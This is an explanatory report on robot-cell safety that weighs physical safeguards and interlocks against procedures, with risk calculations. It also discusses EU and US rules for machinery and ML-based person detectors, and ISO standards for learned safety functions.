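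The best network cut the task time from 27.0 seconds with a laser scanner to 22.8 seconds, a saving of more than 15%. The scanner relies on very conservative assumptions about how far someone may already have reached into its field, so it slows the arm early. The network saves time by letting the arm move fast for longer, which is safe only if its estimate is right. Bricher and Müller tested the system with one person on one task, and they say it is neither certified nor ready for use.

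In *Monitoring RAS operation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues describe a similar system with a camera above the cell. They recommend discarding detections with a confidence below 80%, even detections of people. They expect the next video frames to make up for a missed detection, which would help if someone is briefly out of view but not if the person stays crouched in a pose that the network doesn't recognise. They also warn that a small error in calibrating the camera could lead to a collision, and advise against using the method as a robot's only safety system.

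A firm can still use such a network if it keeps the laser scanner and lets the network only slow the arm further. If the network then misses someone, the cell is as safe as it was with the scanner alone. The firm loses the 15% saving, which came from letting the network override the scanner's commands to slow the arm.

### What safeguards need from people

People install, adjust, test and repair every safeguard, so each one in the picking cell would depend on their work. A critic can therefore argue, with some justification, that technical assurance is just organisational assurance carried out by the maintenance department.

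| Safeguard | Work it depends on | Possible result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Fence and gate | Closing gaps and testing the switch | The arm keeps running with the gate open |
| Workspace limit | Updating the boundary when the layout changes | The arm reaches into a new walkway |
| Force limiting | Measuring contact again after a change of gripper | A sharp edge cuts someone at a permitted speed |
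| Separation monitoring | Aligning the sensor and measuring the stopping time | The arm starts to brake too late |
| Shield over a learned policy | Keeping the tracking of people accurate | The shield allows a dangerous movement |

Suppose worn brakes lengthen the arm's stopping time in the separation example from 0.4 to 0.6 seconds. The person walks 1.12 metres before the arm stops, and the arm travels 0.3 metres while braking, so the protective distance should be 1.77 metres. The controller keeps using 1.35 metres until somebody measures the stopping time again. Until then, everything seems normal because the arm still stops whenever someone approaches, even though it stops too late.

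The choice of safeguards depends on people too. Chemweno, Pintelon and Decre's review of research on robots that work beside people, *Orienting safety assurance with outcomes of hazard analysis and risk assessment*, found that published work often leaves unclear how designers get from a hazard analysis to particular safeguards, which makes it hard to check whether the safeguards are sufficient. COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications*, a protocol for testing such sensors with a high-speed camera, requires the user to finish the risk assessment first. If that assessment overlooks technicians who climb in from behind, a sensor at the front can pass every test and still not protect them.

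No safety assurance is purely technical, then, but the two kinds are still far from equal. The main difference is how often a person has to get something right. Suppose a gate switch fails dangerously once in a million hours on average, and only a test reveals the fault. If technicians test it every *T* hours, a fault stays hidden for T/2 hours on average. The chance that the switch is out of order at a random moment is then about

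λT/2 = 10⁻⁶ × 2,000/2 = 0.001

for a failure rate λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour and a test every 2,000 hours, or about every twelve weeks of continuous running. Now suppose the technicians are careless and overlook one faulty switch in ten. The average fault stays hidden for about 1,220 hours instead of 1,000, and the chance rises from 1.0 to about 1.2 in 1,000. If they forgot lockout equally often, one entry in ten would be unprotected, about eighty times as many.

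Forgetting the padlock puts someone at risk on that same entry, whereas a careless test of the switch does harm only if the switch has failed. The tester also has a checklist and is not trying to free a stuck carton, and a colleague can repeat the test the next day. But if nobody tests the switch for ten years, the chance that it is out of order averages about 4% over that time.

The calculation covers only random faults in the switch, which makes safeguards look more reliable than they are. A mistake in installation affects every entry until someone finds it. If one cell in a hundred has a wrongly wired gate, the average chance of failure across all cells rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 11 in 1,000, and people in the affected cell trust a gate that has never worked. Someone can find the mistake with a single test before the first shift, by opening the gate from outside while the arm moves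 slowly and checking that the arm stops.

Simple safeguards need the least upkeep. A mechanical stop needs occasional inspection, while a camera that tracks people needs calibration, cleaning and enough light.

### The layers of the picking cell

Because every layer can fail, firms usually combine several. Suppose people make fifty dangerous approaches a year to the picking arm, meaning that they are about to come within its reach while it could move. The procedure fails 1 time in 100, and the supervisor misses 1 in 10 of the approaches that it fails to prevent. If these failures are independent, the number of unprotected events a year is

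50 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.05

or one in twenty years. An unprotected event is not yet an injury, since the arm may happen not to move.

The failures are probably not independent, since a rushed shift weakens both layers. If time pressure makes the supervisor miss half of these approaches, the result is

50 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.25

or one in four years. The rate to use is the supervisor's miss rate at the moments when the procedure has failed, and ordinary drills do not measure it. These moments make up only 1% of the fifty approaches. A supervisor who misses 50% of them and 9.6% of the others still misses 10% overall, so the firm would see the same average as before.

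An interlock that fails 1 time in 1,000, independently of the people, reduces the figure to

0.25 × 0.001 = 0.00025

or one in 4,000 years. The interlock contributes more than the procedure and the supervisor together, who under time pressure reduce the fifty approaches by a factor of only 200.

The process industries, such as oil and chemicals, have long had to decide how much risk reduction a calculation like this may credit to people. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), notes that some practitioners give an operator's response to an alarm no credit, while others credit it with reducing risk more than tenfold.

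The main standard for safety systems in these industries is IEC 61511. Under its 2003 guidance, a firm that claims an operator's response reduces risk by more than a factor of ten must design the whole chain to the standard, including the sensor, the alarm, the response and the operator's equipment. Even for a smaller claim, the firm must describe the response in writing, train the operator and allow enough time to respond. The guidance sets much the same limit for an ordinary control system not built to the standard. IEC (2016) has since replaced the 2003 edition.

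The picking cell's supervisor, who misses 1 approach in 10, is exactly at the limit, and time pressure reduces the justified credit to a factor of two. Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011), a guide to this kind of analysis, calls for evidence that the person acts fast enough. It accepts records of responses to real alarms, drills, expert judgement, generic data or predictions, though these vary considerably in strength. When someone is already within reach of a fast arm, the supervisor is too slow to justify any credit.

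The standard's limit on operator response does not apply directly to the entry procedure, because following a procedure is not a response to an alarm. The more lenient 2003 guidance often allows analysts to leave an operator's mistake out of the list of causes if a permit or a lock-off device controls the action. That seems too lenient unless the firm has counted how often people follow the procedure, given that people at Ajin entered cells in front of their supervisors without using locks. A cautious firm might instead treat the procedure and supervision as a single human layer, because the same shift carries out both, and credit them with a combined factor of ten.

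| Assumption about people | Unprotected events a year without the interlock | With the interlock |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure and supervisor fail independently | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| Supervisor misses half under time pressure | 0.25 | 0.00025 |
| One human layer with a factor of ten | 5 | 0.005 |

The estimates in the table differ by a factor of 100, although they are all for the same cell. On the most cautious assumption, the cell has five unprotected events a year without the interlock and one every 200 years with it.

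Technical layers can also share causes of failure. The 2003 guidance gives the example of two identical safety systems that each reduce a risk by a factor of about 3,300. The same specification or programming error, maintenance mistake or corrosion can disable both, so the guidance rejects multiplying the two factors to claim a combined reduction of more than ten million. According to the guidance, a second system built from different components is preferable. In the picking cell, this could be a floor scanner that works on a different principle from the gate switch and sends its stop signal by a separate route.

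The interlock and the people can also fail for the same reason. If someone tapes a spare key into the gate switch, so that the interlock is out of action 5% of the time, and this is unrelated to skipped lockout, the interlock fails about 51 times in 1,000. Unprotected events then rise from 0.00025 to about 0.013 a year, or one in 78 years. But if people both skip lockout and tape the switch because the line is behind schedule, the interlock might be out of action in half of the cases where the cell needs it. All three layers then fail from the same cause, and unprotected events rise to 0.125 a year, or one in eight years.

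German safety specialists estimated that about one machine in ten has a permanently defeated safeguard. A gate switch that accepts only its own coded key makes tampering harder. Technicians also have less reason to defeat the switch if the gate unlocks within seconds of a stop request and the arm has a slow mode that lets them watch the gripper from inside the gate.

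## What laws and standards allow procedures to do

In Europe, it would almost certainly be illegal for a supplier to save money on the picking cell by fitting the gate with a padlock instead of an interlock and adding a line to the handbook that tells technicians to switch off the robot before they go in. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, makes the three-step order of ISO 12100 a legal duty. Manufacturers must first "eliminate hazards or, if that is not possible, minimise risks" through design, and then take protective measures against the risks they cannot eliminate. The last step is to "inform users of the residual risks" and specify any training or protective equipment people need. The Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation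 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe.

### What a manufacturer may leave to procedures

Warnings and training may deal only with residual risk. The requirements are mandatory, but a manufacturer who cannot fully meet one with current technology must come as close as possible. A recital (an introductory paragraph that explains a law but is not itself binding) adds that economic requirements also count. A manufacturer might therefore be able to justify leaving out an expensive safeguard, but could hardly justify leaving out a cheap one such as a gate switch.

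The European Union also sets requirements for many of the tasks that firms tend to cover with procedures.

| Task | What the manufacturer must provide | What a procedure can add |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an interlocked gate | A stop command on opening, and no start until the gate closes | Lockout before anyone goes in |
| Working with a guard open and the power on | A mode that blocks all other modes, moves the robot only while someone holds a control, reduces the risk and ignores signals from the sensors | Who may select the mode |
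| Clearing a jam | Protective devices and tools for safe unblocking, where jams are likely | The steps to follow |
| Restarting | A clear view of the danger zone from the controls, or a system that prevents starting while someone is inside | A check that the cell is empty |
| Stopping in an emergency | A stop device that backs up the other safeguards | Training in when to use it |

The mode for working with a guard open would have helped at the fertiliser factory in Western Australia, where an operator set off a palletiser by walking into its light sensor. In such a mode the sensor cannot start a dangerous movement. (If a machine cannot meet all the conditions for the mode at once, it needs other measures that make the area safe to enter.)

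The Regulation allows a person's check as an alternative to a sensor when a machine is restarted. If the operator can see the whole danger zone from the controls, the manufacturer may rely on the operator to check it. If part of the zone is hidden, for example by a pallet, the control system has to prevent the start. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning and leave people time to get out or stop it from starting.

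Manufacturers must also design for people who break the rules. Foreseeable human errors during operation must not lead to hazardous situations, and the risk assessment must include misuse that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". After the Ajin case, a manufacturer could hardly claim that no one could predict operators would reach past a guard to wipe a sensor. Under one recital, however, a machine is non-compliant only in conditions that could result from behaviour that is "lawful" as well as predictable. A manufacturer might argue that skipping a legally required lockout is not lawful, but the Regulation's definition of foreseeable misuse does not contain the word "lawful".

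Designers must also reduce operators' fatigue and stress as far as possible, taking into account the principle of avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". A plan that depends on someone watching the robot arm for hours conflicts with this requirement. As with the supervisory function for driverless forklifts, a person may watch the machine, but its basic protection must work without supervision.

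The rules also provide some technical support for approving updates. A machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs to run safely, and it must record changes to its software or configuration. The log of safety software versions uploaded after sale must cover five years. A site manager could at least use these records to discover that a supplier had replaced the person detector overnight. The control system must also prevent settings changes that could lead to hazardous situations. If raising the threshold for detecting people from 0.8 to 0.9 could endanger someone, the manufacturer must block that setting, not just ask shift leaders in the handbook to leave it alone.

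The law provides for cases where procedures keep failing. The European Commission can move a category of machinery onto the law's strictest list if the category carries a serious inherent risk and similar serious or fatal accidents keep happening, including accidents from residual risks that the manufacturer believed training could reduce. Manufacturers of machines on that list must involve an independent assessor. Member states must supply the accident data every five years. The draft minutes of an April meeting, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), record that a contractor was analysing these data and having trouble with inconsistent national records. Industry and member states wanted the analysis to establish whether the machine had been at fault in each accident. This focus on fault could become a weakness if investigators stop once they find that a worker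 broke a rule, because the machine may also have lacked a proper safeguard.

### What the employer has to do

The Machinery Regulation covers the design and construction of machines. It lets member states set rules to protect workers during installation and use, as long as those rules do not allow changes to a machine that conflict with the Regulation. These national rules implement EU directives on health and safety at work.

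The main EU directive on safety at work, the Framework Directive of 1989, requires employers to avoid risks, combat the remaining ones at source, and prefer measures that protect everyone to measures that protect individuals. Giving workers appropriate instructions comes last on its list of principles. A 2009 directive on work equipment also requires employers to choose suitable equipment, maintain it, inspect it where safety depends on how it was installed, and train the people who use it. People must be able to maintain the equipment while it is shut down or, where that is impossible, take suitable protective measures or work from outside the danger zone.

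An employer has much more reason than a manufacturer to rely on procedures, because the employer has to organise lockouts, inspections and training. But an employer cannot use a procedure to make up for a missing guard, and it still needs procedures when a cell comes with the manufacturer's declaration of conformity. If technicians at the warehouse skip lockout, the employer cannot defend itself by saying that the gate had an interlock when it arrived.

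One firm can have both sets of duties, because the European Union treats anyone who builds a machine for their own use as its manufacturer. A warehouse that assembles its own picking cell from a separately bought arm, gripper and conveyor must carry out the risk assessment, follow the order of measures and write the instructions. It also takes on a manufacturer's duties if it makes a substantial modification to a cell it bought.

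### Lockout in the United States

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates employers, not the firms that make their robots, and has no standard specifically for robots. Its main rule for people who go inside machines is the lockout standard, which Ajin pleaded guilty to violating. The standard requires employers to write procedures for controlling hazardous energy, provide the equipment, train workers and inspect each procedure at least once a year. Federal law therefore relies mainly on procedures to protect workers during maintenance, when most of the robot deaths that Layne counted occurred.

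The annual inspection is weak evidence that people follow the procedure. If an inspector watches one lockout and it goes well, the calculation used earlier for test records gives

(1 − p)¹ = 0.05, so p = 0.95

This single observation is compatible with people skipping up to 95% of lockouts. An inspector can still learn a good deal by asking technicians how they do the job and whether the written steps fit the machine, so the inspection is more useful for checking the procedure than for measuring compliance.

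The standard covers servicing and maintenance where an unexpected start or a release of energy could injure someone. It covers servicing during normal production only if workers must remove or bypass a guard, or put part of their body into a danger zone. Even then, it exempts minor tool changes, adjustments and other minor servicing, but only if the work is routine, repetitive and integral to production, and the employer uses other measures that protect people effectively.

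Suppose cartons stick in the picking cell several times a shift, and freeing one takes ten seconds. This work might count as routine, repetitive and integral to production, but the employer would still need effective protection, such as an interlocked gate and a control that prevents a restart while the technician is inside. Replacing a broken gripper would not qualify, even with that protection. The exception therefore lets an employer replace full lockout with another effective measure for some small jobs, and in a robot cell that measure will usually be technical.

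American robot makers follow much the same design rules as European ones, but the rules are enforced differently. The Association for Advancing Automation, a US trade body, published ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the national adoption of ISO 10218:2025. The standard is voluntary, but customers can require it in contracts. When OSHA cites an employer under the general duty to keep a workplace free of recognised serious hazards, it can also use industry standards as evidence that the industry recognises the hazard. An American employer who buys a cell without an interlock may therefore be cited, but the supplier has not broken a federal rule on the order of protective measures, because none exists for machinery.

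### Does a frozen model evolve?

One distinction in EU law resembles the intuition behind the argument for procedures. Most manufacturers may assess their own machines, but a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state, must assess any safety component or built-in system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". The EU does not define "self-evolving". The term could cover only models that keep changing in use, which would exclude frozen models, or it could also cover training, in which case nearly every learned safety function would need assessment by a notified body.

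Intertek (2025), a testing company, offers the broad reading, arguing that what a system can do matters under the Regulation, not when it learned to do it. A frozen neural network that monitors a machine for anomalies can respond to patterns it has never seen, and Intertek regards this as evolved behaviour because the ability emerged from training. This reading would also cover reinforcement learning that engineers froze before use. Intertek concedes that the Regulation gives no explicit technical definition of self-evolving behaviour, and it cites "expert interpretations" without naming the experts. It also sells testing and assurance for AI systems, so it stands to gain if more products need assessment. Intertek's shorter post, *Self evolving behaviour in machinery*, claims only that pre-trained models "may fall under" the term.

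Several parts of the Regulation favour the narrow reading. The risk assessment must include hazards that might arise during the machine's lifecycle from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which makes most sense for a machine that changes after sale. The listed category also contains both "self-evolving behaviour" and "machine learning", and the first term would add nothing if all machine learning were self-evolving. Another problem with Intertek's argument is that a frozen model can no longer adapt to data, though it may once have done so.

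The recitals are less one-sided. One explains that systems with self-evolving behaviour belong on the strict list because of their data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity. A frozen camera model also depends on data and is opaque, even if it never learns again. The next recital exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen model seems to meet the first condition. It is doubtful that it meets the second, because engineers programmed the training and the surrounding code, but not what the model recognises as a person.

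On balance, the wording supports the narrow reading, but the reasons given for the strict list partly support the broad one. European courts consider a law's purpose as well as its wording, so a manufacturer cannot be sure of winning with either reading.

| Learned function | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Box-finder behind a fence | Manufacturer may assess it | Manufacturer may assess it |
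| Frozen person detector, sold as a separate safety device | Manufacturer may assess it if harmonised standards cover every requirement | Notified body |
| Frozen person detector, built in by the maker of the cell | Manufacturer can probably assess it | Notified body |
| Person detector that keeps learning in use | Notified body | Notified body |

Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has formally cited under a law. A product that meets them is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. EUROGIP reports that no such standards for AI exist yet under the Machinery Regulation, so the maker of a separate person detector currently seems to need a notified body on either reading. The dispute therefore matters most for detectors that a manufacturer builds into its own cell.

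A detector that the supplier retrains every three months is an intermediate case. On the narrow reading it does not evolve by itself, because engineers decide when to retrain it and whether to release the result. If the supplier plans these updates from the start, the risk assessment should still cover them. A model that retrains itself every night but needs a person's approval in the morning is harder to classify, and the words "or partially" could well include it.

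The classification also affects duties unrelated to notified bodies. Autonomous machinery with self-evolving behaviour may not act beyond its defined task and movement space, people must be able to correct it at all times, and records of its safety-related decisions must be kept for a year. Where relevant, it must also respond adequately to people and communicate what it is going to do and why. These rules closely resemble the requirements that the TNO experts discussed in 2018, and they include the word "why", which the experts had replaced. On the narrow reading, none of these rules applies to an arm that runs a frozen policy, although such an arm can also move its elbow into space that its makers never expected it to use.

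Under either reading, a manufacturer cannot replace safeguards with procedures, because the order of measures applies to every machine. The readings differ only on the extra duties and on who checks the result. Safety is a good reason to have a notified body check a frozen person detector, since its misses are just as dangerous as those of a detector that keeps learning. But the notified body cannot supply missing test evidence, so if the manufacturer has tested the detector on only 300 people, the assessment rests on those tests alone.

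### What the Commission's guide may settle

The European Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation, and one of the five groups drafting it deals with AI. At the April 2026 meeting, the drafters asked the expert group for its views on unresolved questions. The draft minutes record no position on what "self-evolving" means. According to the minutes, the expert group may approve the guide chapter by chapter, so the AI chapter could appear before the rest. The Commission has provisionally scheduled the next meeting for 22 October 2026.

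A clear guide would help manufacturers and notified bodies, but it would not end the dispute. The Commission confirmed at the meeting that the guide will be "purely supportive and non-binding". In a discussion of whether the guide could resolve an ambiguity about seat belts, member states warned that courts would ultimately follow the legal text and that only an amendment could settle the matter. The same would hold for self-evolving behaviour, so a manufacturer who relied on a favourable sentence in the guide could still lose in court.

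### The change to the AI Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, to avoid overlap between the Act and the Machinery Regulation. For products in Section A, the Act's requirements for high-risk AI apply directly, so a machine with a high-risk AI system would have had to meet them as well as those of the Machinery Regulation. For products in Section B, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and the requirements for high-risk AI reach manufacturers through the product law instead.

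The Commission must therefore add new AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are legal measures that it adopts itself but that Parliament or the Council can block. The requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, as well as on matters such as risk management, data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. They must apply by 2 August 2028.

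EUROGIP's August 2026 account mentions no draft of the future acts, and EUROGIP expects the practical effect of the change to depend on their content. If the acts arrive only at the deadline, the gap after the Machinery Regulation takes effect will be a little over eighteen months. In the meantime, manufacturers must still meet the existing safety requirements, which apply in full to machines with AI. Until the Commission cites standards for machinery, manufacturers may also use standards cited under the AI Act to show that a high-risk system complies.

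The change makes the dispute over frozen models more important. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, an AI system that serves as a safety component is high-risk only if the product requires third-party assessment. On the narrow reading, a frozen person detector built into a picking cell might not need this assessment. The new AI requirements would then not apply to it either, because they cover only high-risk systems.

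The Commission will need to word the new requirement for human oversight carefully. The AI Act requires that people can understand a high-risk system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and stop the system if necessary. These requirements are sensible for software that recommends a decision to a doctor, who has time to think, but a supervisor beside a fast robot arm often has less than a second to react. Unless the Commission makes clear that oversight is required in addition to the order of measures, a manufacturer could claim to meet the new requirement with a trained supervisor and a stop button, although the Regulation treats that button as a backup.

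### Standards for learned functions

The law can require a safeguard, but engineers also need standards to determine how well it must perform. The European Commission and the European standards bodies have been reviewing around 670 existing machinery standards to see whether they fit the new Regulation. The Commission will add restrictions where standards do not cover new requirements, such as those on AI.

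According to a paper France presented to the expert group, the draft revision of ISO 12100 would allow alternatives to fixed or interlocked guards where these are impractical, which appears incompatible with the Regulation's requirement for physical barriers. Some participants thought guards should not be the only acceptable solution, but the group broadly agreed that the draft needs to be brought into line with the Regulation. The outcome could determine how far a manufacturer may rely on sensors alone in a cell without a fence.

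Three ISO documents bear on the learned parts of a robot, and each leaves the fenceless picking cell with a problem:

- ISO 10218:2025 sets requirements for a robot's safety functions, including the reliability of the controls that carry them out. It gives no method for showing that a trained network detects people reliably enough.
- ISO/TR 22100-5, the technical report from 2021 on machine learning in machinery, applies the ordinary risk assessment to the box-finder but not to the person detector, because it excludes AI in the safety system.
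- ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024 on AI and functional safety, does cover AI in safety functions. It describes useful properties and methods but, like any technical report, contains no requirements that a product could meet.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I systems under existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that would give the system the properties it needs. No such methods are known for Class III. The decision tree that checks for faults in the die-casting plant could plausibly belong to Class I, because people can read it. A camera network that detects people belongs to Class II at best, and its maker has to show that the chosen methods are good enough.

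The report separately classifies how a machine uses AI, and networks that carry out a safety function need the most scrutiny. This gives manufacturers a practical reason to keep learned models out of safety functions, as does Winther and Fredriksen's argument for separation.

Performance levels show how much the standards leave open. At 200 entries a day, about 8.3 people an hour enter the picking cell. A network that misses one person in 1,000 would miss

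8.3 × 0.001 = 0.0083 people per hour

The limit for level d is one dangerous failure in a million hours. If each miss counted as a dangerous failure, the network's failure rate would be more than 8,000 times that limit. The comparison is rough, because performance levels grade only the hardware, and a network can misjudge a picture while its hardware works perfectly. A manufacturer could therefore have a level d circuit between the camera and the motors and still have no accepted figure for how often the network may miss someone. The manufacturer has to propose that figure and defend it with test evidence, to a notified body if the detector needs one.
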